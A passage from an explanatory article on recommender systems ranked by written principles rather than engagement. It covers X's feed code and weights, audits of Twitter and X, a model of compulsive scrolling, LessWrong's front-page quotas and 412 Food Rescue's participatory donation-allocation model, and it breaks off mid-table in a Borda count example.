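# Recommender Systems Built on Stated Principles Instead of Engagement

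## How a feed is ranked and where a principle can enter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. Recommenders choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, the songs on a streaming service and the products on a shop's front page. Most large recommenders rank items by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. A smaller and more varied group ranks by a principle, which is a written statement of what a ranking should favour, avoid or guarantee. A single user, a community, the software's designer or a legislature may write the principle. Both kinds rank items through much the same process, and a principle can enter it at several points, with different effects at each.

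### From the whole stock to one screen

A feed is built in three stages. Retrieval selects candidates from the platform's content, and scoring gives each candidate a number. A final step removes some of the high scorers or re-ranks them (changes their order) before the user sees the feed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024), a synthesis by 22 authors from universities, civil society and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, places moderation before these stages, when the platform removes items that break its policies. Retrieval then cuts the stock from possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand.

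X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, which makes it the best-documented large example. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) followed a single post through the 2025 version. The software gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and others selected by models of the viewer's interests. It discards posts that are older than 48 hours or that the viewer has already seen. A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each remaining post, and the software adds the predictions into a score. It then multiplies the score by correcting factors. Under the code's default settings, a reply from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. Finally, the software mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and account suggestions.

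In the version that X (2026) described in May, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, makes the predictions. It learns what is relevant from each user's history of likes, replies and shares, and X removed nearly all the hand-written inputs previously used for prediction. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so variety has to come from a later step, which lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one near the top.

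### The weighted score

The usual score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this viewer will take a certain action on this post, such as liking or replying to it. Each w is the number of points the platform gives that action, which is negative for blocking, muting and reporting.

X published its current weights in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* that copying a post's link counts for about 20 points; a reply, a quote or a share by direct message for 5; a follow for 4; a repost for 1; and a like for 0.5. A post with a 1% chance of having its link copied gains as much (0.01 × 20 = 0.2) as a post with a 40% chance of a like (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). Platforms change such numbers often. Twitter had already revised its 2023 formula once when the Knight First Amendment Institute published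 *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and a reply, worth 13.5 points in 2023, is now worth 5.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the formula's probabilities from its weights. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. An engagement feed therefore already contains a view of what people ought to see, but platforms usually don't state that view in a form users could read and dispute.

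### Why behaviour became the main signal

The Netflix Prize, a competition that opened in 2006, rewarded accurate prediction of film ratings on held-out data, and recommender research came to treat predicting ratings as its central problem. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) notes that most platforms now collect purchases, search patterns and viewing time instead of explicit ratings. These platforms therefore train their models on behaviour. The change probably happened largely because behavioural data is more plentiful. Every visit produces some, while a survey question reaches only a small fraction of users and posts.

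Ranking by behaviour also keeps people on the platform. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected the evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Such experiments compare chronological feeds with the platform's full ranking, which uses much besides engagement, so the figures measure the effect of the whole ranking system.

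Ekstrand and Willemsen made the classic case against relying on behaviour alone in *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (2016). Recommenders were then both run and evaluated on behavioural data, so a system that was wrong about its users would still pass its own tests. They proposed asking people what they think of the items, how much control they want and how they perceive the system, wherever the answers could be useful. Their sharpest example is a recommender that helps someone change a habit, since that person wants help doing something other than what their past choices would predict.

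Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. Brown argues that clicks record the first kind of desire and are poor evidence of the second. Stated preferences can also be wrong, because people misjudge themselves or give the answer that sounds good. Researchers have run experiments on Twitter to measure the gap between stated and revealed preferences.

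No large platform ranks by engagement alone. Brown reproduces a simplified formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that gives a post 1 point for a predicted like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share, and subtracts 6 for a probable fake account, 7 for low-quality news and 10 for clickbait. Real formulas often have hundreds of such extra terms, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop were already predicting users' answers to survey questions about individual posts. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

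### Who writes the principle

Before software can apply a principle such as "show people a range of political views", someone has to turn it into a rule precise enough to compute. Stray and colleagues describe how a company does this, using the example of a news service that wants political diversity. The team first checks whether exposure to opposing views might backfire. It then writes a question for human raters, such as whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and trains a model on the answers. The team adds the model's output to the ranking and tests the new version on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone.

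Their procedure starts after somebody has chosen the value. They list how to choose it, and how to weigh the interests of everyone affected, as a major open problem. With the help of a workshop of about 40 people, they compiled some thirty values relevant to recommenders, from privacy to awe, but did not rank them by importance.

Who writes a principle affects whom it binds and who has to agree to it. A single user who mutes a word or asks for less celebrity news affects only their own feed and needs nobody's consent, but has to do the work alone. Members of a group need a procedure for settling their disagreements. A designer can set a default that applies one principle to millions of people, most of whom will have had no say in it. Legislatures mostly act through the designer, by requiring a company to offer a certain kind of feed.

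People who share a task or a community, and who set or maintain their ranking rules together, form what can be called a collaborative setting. The term is easily confused with collaborative filtering, an old and common technique for predicting one person's behaviour or ratings from those of similar people. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate the technique with a viewer called Peter. The system finds three people who liked the same films as Peter and recommends *Forrest Gump* because all three also liked it. A later version gives every user and every film a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, and multiplies the two lists to predict how well the user and the film match. The people whose ratings are used never meet or agree on anything, and most do not know that the calculation is happening. Members of a collaborative setting decide what the ranking is for, though they may well use collaborative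 filtering to carry out that decision.

### Ways to encode a principle

The crudest method is a filter, which removes every item that meets a condition. X, for example, removes posts containing a word the viewer has muted, regardless of their score. Anyone can check whether such a filter works, but it ignores context, so muting a slur also hides posts that quote the slur to condemn it.

A designer can instead add a term to the score, as with the 10 points off for clickbait. This changes a post's chances of ranking high, but a post with enough predicted engagement will still come out on top. Li and Gao examined this weakness in a simulation of X's 2023 algorithm, which they fitted to posts about the 2024 US election. They point out that in a weighted sum, enough expected likes can always make up for a lack of expected replies. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts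 that linked to unreliable sites, and sometimes increased it. They then tried a gate, which multiplies the whole score by a number between 0 and 1 and cuts it sharply when predicted replies and quotes are low. At a strict setting, the gate reduced the unreliable sites' share of exposure by about 8%. It did not push down posts whose individual claims were misleading, but the result suggests that the form of the formula can matter more than the weights in it.

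A quota reserves a share of places for some kind of item, and a floor sets a minimum, say two local stories in every ten. Both concern the feed as a whole, so they belong in the final adjustment, after each item has its own score. Either can be met over a longer period rather than on every screen. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that enforcing fairness at every step may significantly cut short-term engagement, and they prefer a softer goal that the system pursues over time.

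Changing retrieval is less visible than any of these and can be more powerful, because later stages can only rearrange what retrieval delivers. X's 2025 code contains extra retrieval channels for posts and videos labeled "evergreen". The channels are off by default, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that shows how an item qualifies. A community can also change retrieval openly, for example by limiting its feed to accounts on a list that members maintain. This applies the community's principle before any post is scored.

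The last method, an aggregation rule, combines many people's judgements into one ranking, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose five members rate two posts from 1 to 5. The first post gets 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and the second gets 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. The posts tie if ranked by mean, since both average 3.4. Ranking by median puts the first post ahead, 5 to 3. Ranking by lowest rating, which protects whoever objects most, puts the second ahead, 3 to 1. Bridging rules, which favour items approved by people who usually disagree, are more elaborate aggregation rules.

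### Three posts and one principle

To see how the choice of method affects a feed, suppose members of a neighbourhood forum write down this principle: favour posts that help people here get something done, and keep out personal insults. The feed has three posts to rank: a joke insulting a local councillor, a photograph of a dog, and a call for volunteers to clear a storm drain. A like is worth 1 point, a reply 5 and a share 10. Members have also rated how helpful each post is, from 0 to 1.

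| Post | Chance of like | Chance of reply | Chance of share | Engagement score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Dog | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| Drain | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.9 |

Assume every reader sees the first item, half see the second and a fifth see the third. Ranking by engagement puts the joke first, the dog second and the drain third. The feed's expected engagement is then 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 1.50 points.

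| Method | Order | Expected engagement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | joke, dog, drain | 1.50 | none |
| Filter on insults | dog, drain | 1.05 | 30% |
| Added term, 0.5 × helpfulness | joke, drain, dog | 1.41 | 6% |
| Added term, 1 × helpfulness | drain, joke, dog | 1.16 | 23% |
| Quota: a helpful post in the top two | joke, drain, dog | 1.41 | 6% |

The loss from the filter looks large partly because the example has no other post to fill the empty place. A fourth post with a score of 0.45 would reduce the loss to 24%.

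With the added term, the order of the posts depends on the term's weight. Below 0.375, the order does not change. Between 0.375 and about 0.56, the drain post passes the dog post, and above that it passes the joke post too. Nobody on the forum would have a strong opinion about whether the weight should be 0.5 or 0.6, but that choice determines which post comes first.

The quota and the lighter added term produce the same feed today. But if the joke and the dog drew twice the engagement, the added term would put the drain last, while the quota would keep it second. Neither rule removes the insult. The filter does, but it leaves the dog at the top of a feed meant to help people get things done. The forum's sentence contains two demands, so it needs two rules. Applying the filter together with the lighter term ranks the drain first and the dog second, at a loss of 40%.

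Those losses are forecasts for a single screen and may not last. Cunningham and colleagues cite two cases. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was rising. However, the platforms chose these quality measures themselves, and a community's principle may not make up for lost engagement in the same way.

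### Difficulties that recur

The words in a principle are usually vaguer than the people who write them notice. People still argue over what counts as hate speech, but a recommender has to use one definition. Having a language model apply the principle doesn't settle the definition. X's 2025 code can use labels such as "slop" and "low quality" from the company's model Grok, and Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of either in the release.

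Principles also conflict with each other, as free expression does with safety. Stray and colleagues add a less obvious conflict, between protecting a user's privacy by not guessing whether they have a disease and giving them an early warning that might help.

Even a clear principle has to be measured, and the available measurements are weak. One platform's predictions of users' survey answers typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the real answers. The wording of the question also matters, because people respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

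A principle that depends on each user's effort will reach few people unless the effort is very small. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. Meta found that 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

Revenue is the remaining difficulty, since platforms earn money from engagement. If a change serves a principle but lowers engagement, teams inside the company negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. Even if the change is approved, a later change by another team can undo the gain unnoticed. Some companies therefore set a guardrail, a numeric limit on how far any new feature may lower the measure that stands for the principle.

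## What engagement picks and what people say they want: Twitter and LessWrong

An engagement feed serves people well if they react to what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, tested this on 806 American Twitter users. Twitter's ranking favoured angry political tweets, but the users said they wanted the political tweets it picked less than those in a chronological feed. In 2024 the operators of LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence, found a similar problem on their front page. They accepted fewer clicks to fix it, which would be harder for a company that sells advertising.

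### The Twitter audit

Researchers already knew that emotional posts draw more engagement, but not whether Twitter's ranking was spreading such posts or people were choosing to follow emotional accounts. Milli and colleagues compared each person's ranked feed with a chronological feed of the latest tweets from accounts that person followed. They also asked participants about every tweet, because the comparison alone couldn't rule out that someone who follows a newspaper prefers its angriest tweets.

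In February 2023, a browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each participant's ranked feed, hiding the page while it worked. The researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from followed accounts at the same time. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, reporting which emotions each tweet's author expressed, which they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the political leaning and any hostility towards the author's opponents, and said whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

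| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
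| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium, so the ranking's clearest effect was on anger. Participants had almost no preference between the two feeds as a whole, and they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less. Yet Twitter's internal experiments show that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed.

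The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether their feeds keep people coming back. But readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including slightly more happiness. Participants might have misread tweets from people they disagree with, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets separately. Its judgments showed the same pattern.

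The participants were younger than Twitter users overall (53% were under 35, compared with 33% in a 2020 national survey) and more often Democrats. The audit also recorded people's feelings right after they read a tweet, and those feelings may not last. When Facebook and Instagram changed their ranking for some users in 2020, researchers found no significant change in affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other, over up to three months.

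A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap and suggests a cause. It surveyed 715 American users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model then labelled the values in the posts available to each user. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between users' values and those that X's ranking amplified was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

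People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. This is probably because people often reply to argue. X's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, and the weights X published in August 2026 still give a reply ten times the weight. A user who argues with a post may therefore get more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues have not run an experiment to test whether arguing explains the result for replies, and their data on individual behaviour is thin, with 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

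### A third feed, ranked by people's answers

Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to simulate a feed ranked by stated preference. Each participant had rated roughly twenty tweets. A tweet got 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten tweets with the most points made up that participant's new feed, with ties broken at random.

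This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and hostile, but nearly all of that drop came from showing people fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side were rarer than in the engagement feed, but attacks on the other side were about as common. How readers felt about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

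The question may be part of the problem. Someone who dislikes insults and someone who dislikes opponents will both say no to an insulting tweet from an opponent, and their answers count the same way in the score. The pool of tweets was also narrow. About half came from the engagement feed, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to promote. A platform could search a far larger pool.

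The researchers then tried breaking ties in points by putting tweets without hostility first. This greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the increase in tweets from the reader's own side. The tie-break adds a principle of the designer's to the users' preferences, but it applies only where users have expressed no preference between two tweets.

Stated preferences do not always favour one's own group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and others, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may favour their own race or religion mostly by reflex but their own party on purpose. If so, asking them to reflect would correct only the racial or religious bias.

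### How more time can mean less benefit

A company could make its users worse off while trying to please them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, concluding that the guest loves chips, but the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

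Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if it likes the item, the user moves straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how visits tend to go. In the model, the user's real benefit is the reflective self's benefit.

Four numbers describe a visit:

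- v is the value of an item to the reflective self, as long as that self is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing during that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The paper calls this "moreishness".

At first the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user keeps going until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and loses the time. Adding the two phases gives:

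items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The first phase then lasts 5 items and brings a benefit of 5. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish. In the third column, each item's value stays at 2. In the fourth, more moreish items are also more valuable, with v = 2 + 0.8p.

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items seen | Benefit if value stays the same | Benefit if value rises too |
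|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |

If value stays the same, the user sees twice as many items and gets no benefit from them. With slightly more moreish content, the expected benefit turns negative and the user stops visiting. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero, with no warning in the figures. If value rises too, some moreishness benefits the user, and the benefit starts to fall only when p passes 0.5. The model therefore gives no reason to remove everything that appeals to impulse.

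The company cannot tell from session length which case it is in. If it had made its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.875 and keeping p at 0, users would again see 8 items, but their benefit would be 8 instead of 2. Kleinberg and colleagues add that good intentions do not solve this problem. An independent browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed by the user's own activity would also promote whatever kept that user scrolling.

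The model shows what can happen but not how often. It also assumes the reflective self is right, although someone who calls an evening of silly videos a waste may have needed the rest. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect the problem to be common. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A system that learns to predict behaviour accurately will therefore favour them.

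One response is to give more weight to behaviour that takes some thought. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on a scale from impulsive to deliberative. Platform staff at the industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues reported on said that bookmarks, follows and longer comments tend to matter more for keeping users than quick reactions do. When YouTube began to count watch time alongside clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first but more people kept coming back. Effort is an imperfect guide, though. Writing a reply takes more effort than liking a post, but Epstein and colleagues found that replies fitted people's values worst.

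### Why people's answers can mislead too

Economists have usually trusted behaviour over survey answers, partly because people forget what they have seen. Meta's regular survey of bad experiences on Facebook and Instagram, for example, asked people to recall the previous seven days. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about each tweet while it was on the screen.

When people say what they want to read, they also describe who they would like to be. Someone can sincerely ask for more articles on housing policy and then scroll past every one. Showing them those articles anyway would make the feed dull and might soon drive them away, but removing the articles because they were skipped would never give the new interest a chance.

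Finally, people may answer to please whoever is asking. Psychologists call the cues from which participants can infer what a researcher hopes to find "demand characteristics." A person who has just rated a dozen tweets for anger and hostility can probably guess which answers look good, and this may have exaggerated the dislike of political tweets in the Twitter audit. It is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same participants said they preferred tweets from their own side, which someone trying to look fair-minded would have had reason to hide.

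Companies try to design around these biases. Cunningham and colleagues report that people answer differently when asked whether a post would anger others instead of whether it angers them, and researchers have long used such indirect questions to get franker replies. Most people choose 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube made four of its five options favourable, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", to spread out the answers.

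A company that chooses the question can test different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding one whose answers justify demoting the posts it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. In such a case, the principle comes from the company, even though users supply the ratings.

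One clear advantage of surveys over clicks is that a platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small number of very active people produce most of the clicks and comments. Most researchers who want to give stated preferences more weight, including Milli and colleagues, would use them alongside engagement data, not in place of it.

### LessWrong gives up some clicks

For years LessWrong ordered its front page with a formula from Hacker News, a technology news site:

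score = karma / (age + b)ᵃ

Karma is the number of points a post has received from readers' votes, and the constants a and b control how quickly posts sink. Readers can easily see what their vote does, but the page shows almost nothing except recent posts. The operators consider being "timeless and not news-driven" a core value of the site, as they explained in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. They doubted that the best posts for a newcomer had all appeared in the past two weeks, and wanted a recommender that would draw on more than ten years of writing.

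The LessWrong team gave Recombee, a commercial recommendation service, data on what people clicked, how they voted and whether they scrolled far enough to reach the comments. A random group of users with the new recommendations clicked 20 to 30% more often than a control group. The team then looked at the posts, and a developer's account, *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, attributes the gain to those with clickbait titles, such as "If you weren't such an idiot...".

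Votes did not help separate good posts from clickable ones. Few readers voted, and those who did voted for clickbait at least as much as for other posts. Old posts got fewer votes, perhaps because voting on them seemed pointless. With no reliable measure of quality in the data, the team checked the lists by eye and made two changes. It made the system rotate its recommendations instead of repeating the same top posts. It also required 50% of recommended posts to be over a year old, 30% to be between 30 days and a year old, and 20% to be newer.

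The quotas directly apply the principle of timelessness. They also offset a bias in the data, since the system had learned mainly from people reading new posts. Because the quotas aren't based on titles, they reduced clickbait only indirectly, by making the system choose from a wider range of posts. An old post with a lurid title can still get through.

The click rate fell, which the team considered an obviously acceptable tradeoff. There is little evidence that readers were better off. The developer rated the results 7 out of 10 for quality and 6 out of 10 for personalisation, and the team briefly interviewed some users.

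The team then made a mixed list the default for logged-in users, with half the posts coming from the old formula and half from the recommender. In a list of 20, the recommender's ten posts would include five over a year old, three of middling age and two recent ones. The half from the old formula is the same for everyone, which gives new posts a predictable audience and members something in common to discuss. The team tried letting the recommender choose the new posts too, but that worked much worse.

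*LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* describes a scrolling feed of posts, comments and short notes that LessWrong introduced in 2025. The feed replaced a chronological list of recent discussion on the front page. The team showed some visitors the old list and others the new feed, then ended the comparison and began removing the switch between them. Readers can adjust how much of each kind of content they get, although the developer expects few to do so. The feed's rules are public, except that suggested posts still come from the opaque recommender behind the mixed list.

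The developer wanted to judge the feed by "unregretted user minutes", perhaps by asking readers now and then how they felt about the time they had spent. Another proposed measure was how quickly the feed led someone to read something substantial. Some readers found the posts better than those in the old list. One already spent more time on LessWrong than they approved of and did not want a feed, and another objected to any personalisation.

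LessWrong could accept fewer clicks because it earns nothing directly from an extra minute of scrolling. The pressure to increase engagement is weaker than at an advertising company, but the developer admits that donors like to see activity rise and that a popular feature improves its builder's reputation. The site's small size also helped. The operators read the site themselves, so they could spot clickbait by looking at a list of posts, and readers could reply to them directly. One reader suggested rewarding posts that bring people back after a week, a month or a quarter.

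LessWrong's operators chose the quotas on their own and heard from readers afterwards, even though the site's members share a community.

### What large platforms know about quality and retention

A commercial platform needs to know whether giving up clicks now will lose or keep users in the long run. In their review (journal version 2025), Cunningham and colleagues found encouraging evidence for quality signals, which score a post the same way for every viewer. Workshop participants generally believed that many of these signals help platforms keep users. Most platforms give the signals substantial weight and accept some short-term loss of engagement, because high-quality posts often have lower predicted engagement. Participants thought quality and engagement conflicted most for politics and health.

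The benefits can take longer to appear than the one or two weeks a typical pre-launch test runs. A company that relied on such tests would have rejected both YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's quality terms, because their benefits appeared only later. It also can't easily calculate the best weights in advance, since that would take many large experiments over long periods.

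A chronological feed can show more content from untrustworthy sources than the normal ranking does, because it lacks the quality signals that the ranking uses to demote them. In the 2020 trial of roughly chronological feeds, the share of content from such sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

The evidence on surveys is more mixed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not. The reviewers knew of no clear public evidence on the question. Most platforms at the workshop used surveys in ranking, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found the practice "far from pervasive" across the wider field. Smaller companies may well lack enough survey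 answers to train a model.

Facebook got some of the same benefit from a simpler signal. It used clicks on the small "X" in the corner of a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding these predictions to its ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

Changing what people see is much easier than changing how they feel about their lives. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after its 2018 move towards "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone six months without it. In most experiments, effects on well-being or polarization are below 0.05 standard deviations, much smaller than the differences that Milli and colleagues found in the tweets. These experiments may miss part of the effect, because publishers also change what they post when a ranking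 changes. One platform advised the workshop that "a narrow scope works", because it is possible to reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers but quite difficult to raise teenagers' general well-being.

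## 412 Food Rescue: stakeholders write the rules of a recommender

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, consulted people before setting any ranking rules, whereas LessWrong consulted them afterwards. The charity sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. It invited the people involved to decide how software should choose which organisation receives a donation. Min Kyung Lee, a researcher in human-computer interaction, led the project. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how each participant helped build a computer model of their own views, and how the models then voted on where a donation should go. The software shows the twelve highest-ranked organisations to a dispatcher, who picks one.

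### The dispatcher's choice

A store with food about to expire calls the charity. A dispatcher finds an organisation to take the food, and a volunteer who has seen the trip on the charity's app delivers it. At the time of the study, a dispatcher could have more than 100 donations to place on a busy day, and 20% of the organisations were receiving 70% of the donations. Nobody had planned this imbalance, but dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had used recently. According to *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* (2024), a post by Food Rescue Hero, which supplies the dispatch software, food may go to whoever answers the phone first on a busy day. This resembles engagement ranking because it rewards organisations for responding, whether or not they need the food more.

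The charity wanted to spread donations more widely and save dispatchers time, but its staff were unsure how much extra driving a fairer spread was worth. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so short trips favour recipients there. Sending food to poorer areas can require longer drives and make drivers harder to recruit. Lee's team defined efficiency as the distance food travels and equity as giving to recipients with greater need. Equal shares are a separate aim that can conflict with need, because an organisation in a very poor area may have a better claim to a second donation than one in a rich area has to its first.

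### The panel and its list of factors

The charity emailed its contacts, and 23 participants joined: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The researchers paid them $10 an hour for four or five sessions over a year, and 15 finished. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a question about education had at least a bachelor's degree.

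The panel did not include the people who eat the food. Lee's team reasoned that these clients rarely know how the food reaches them, and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the pantries and shelters represented their interests instead.

The researchers took the factors from an earlier study of what people around the charity considered fair, by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. They kept eight:

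- travel time
- the number of clients an organisation serves
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- median income there
- the poverty rate there
- weeks since the organisation's last donation
- its donations over the past three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread

The researchers left out the organisation's type and address, in case these led participants to guess at clients' race, gender or age. Participants could weigh the factors as they liked, but the researchers chose which factors to include.

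### Judging pairs and writing rules

In the first session, each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and said which one in each pair should get the food. One recipient might be 10 minutes away and have received a donation last week, while the other might be 40 minutes away, in a much poorer area, and have received nothing for two months. Members of the public answer the same type of question when they volunteer to score videos on the website Tournesol.

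Software used these answers to estimate how much each factor mattered to the participant. The resulting model scores every recipient with a weighted sum, as an engagement score does, but the weights come from one person's judgement of who should get food. Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Suppose someone's weights are 3 for poverty and −2 for travel time. A recipient with 0.8 for poverty and 0.6 for travel time gets 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. Another with 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the model predicts that this person would choose the first. Because people are not always consistent, the model adds random noise to each value. It treats the choice as nearly certain when two values are far apart and as close to a coin toss when they are almost equal. Lee's team also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum was the most accurate and the easiest to explain.

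In the second session, participants wrote their rules directly by assigning points to each factor, perhaps 30 for a very high poverty rate and 10 for a short drive. They then tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. Writing the rules made some people settle questions they had been answering inconsistently. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then judged another 50 to 100 pairs to retrain their learned models.

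The researchers tested both models on 50 new pairs. Among the 14 people with full results, the learned models matched 83% of answers on average, and the written rules matched 78%. Each participant then saw both models as graphs, labelled only X and Y, and went through the cases where the models disagreed. Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model as the better representation of their thinking, and five chose their own rules.

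The preference for learned models is weaker evidence than it looks. Many participants built the learned model last, after writing rules had helped them make up their minds. For some people, the written rules were far more accurate. One volunteer's rules matched 80% of answers, while the learned model matched 56%. Four of the five who kept their rules thought the rules handled the factors better, because a learned model could, for example, give larger organisations extra credit that its owner never intended. The fifth, who ran a shelter and food pantry, kept rules that matched 76% of his answers even though his learned model matched 90%. He believed policy should come from principles, and he did not trust his own case-by-case answers.

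How people were asked also changed what they seemed to value. One staff member favoured poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she judged pairs, because the pairs reminded her of real trips. Both methods record stated preferences, and she answered sincerely each time, but her two answers would send food to different places. She eventually chose the model learned from her pair judgments as the more practical.

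### How the models vote

When a donation comes in, each of the 23 models ranks every eligible recipient. The models for the eight people who left early were learned from the pairs they had judged. The Borda count then combines the rankings. If there are m recipients, first place on a list gets m − 1 points, second place gets m − 2, and last place gets none. The recipients' total points determine the final order.

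Suppose three recipients could take a load of bread. A shelter is 2 miles away and had a donation last week. A pantry is 5 miles away, serves the poorest area, and has received nothing for eight weeks. A youth club is 8 miles away and falls between the other two on need. The dispatcher and the driver rank by distance. A pantry worker puts need first but thinks the club is too far away.

| Voter | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
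|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | shelter | pantry | club |
| Driver | shelter | pantry | club |
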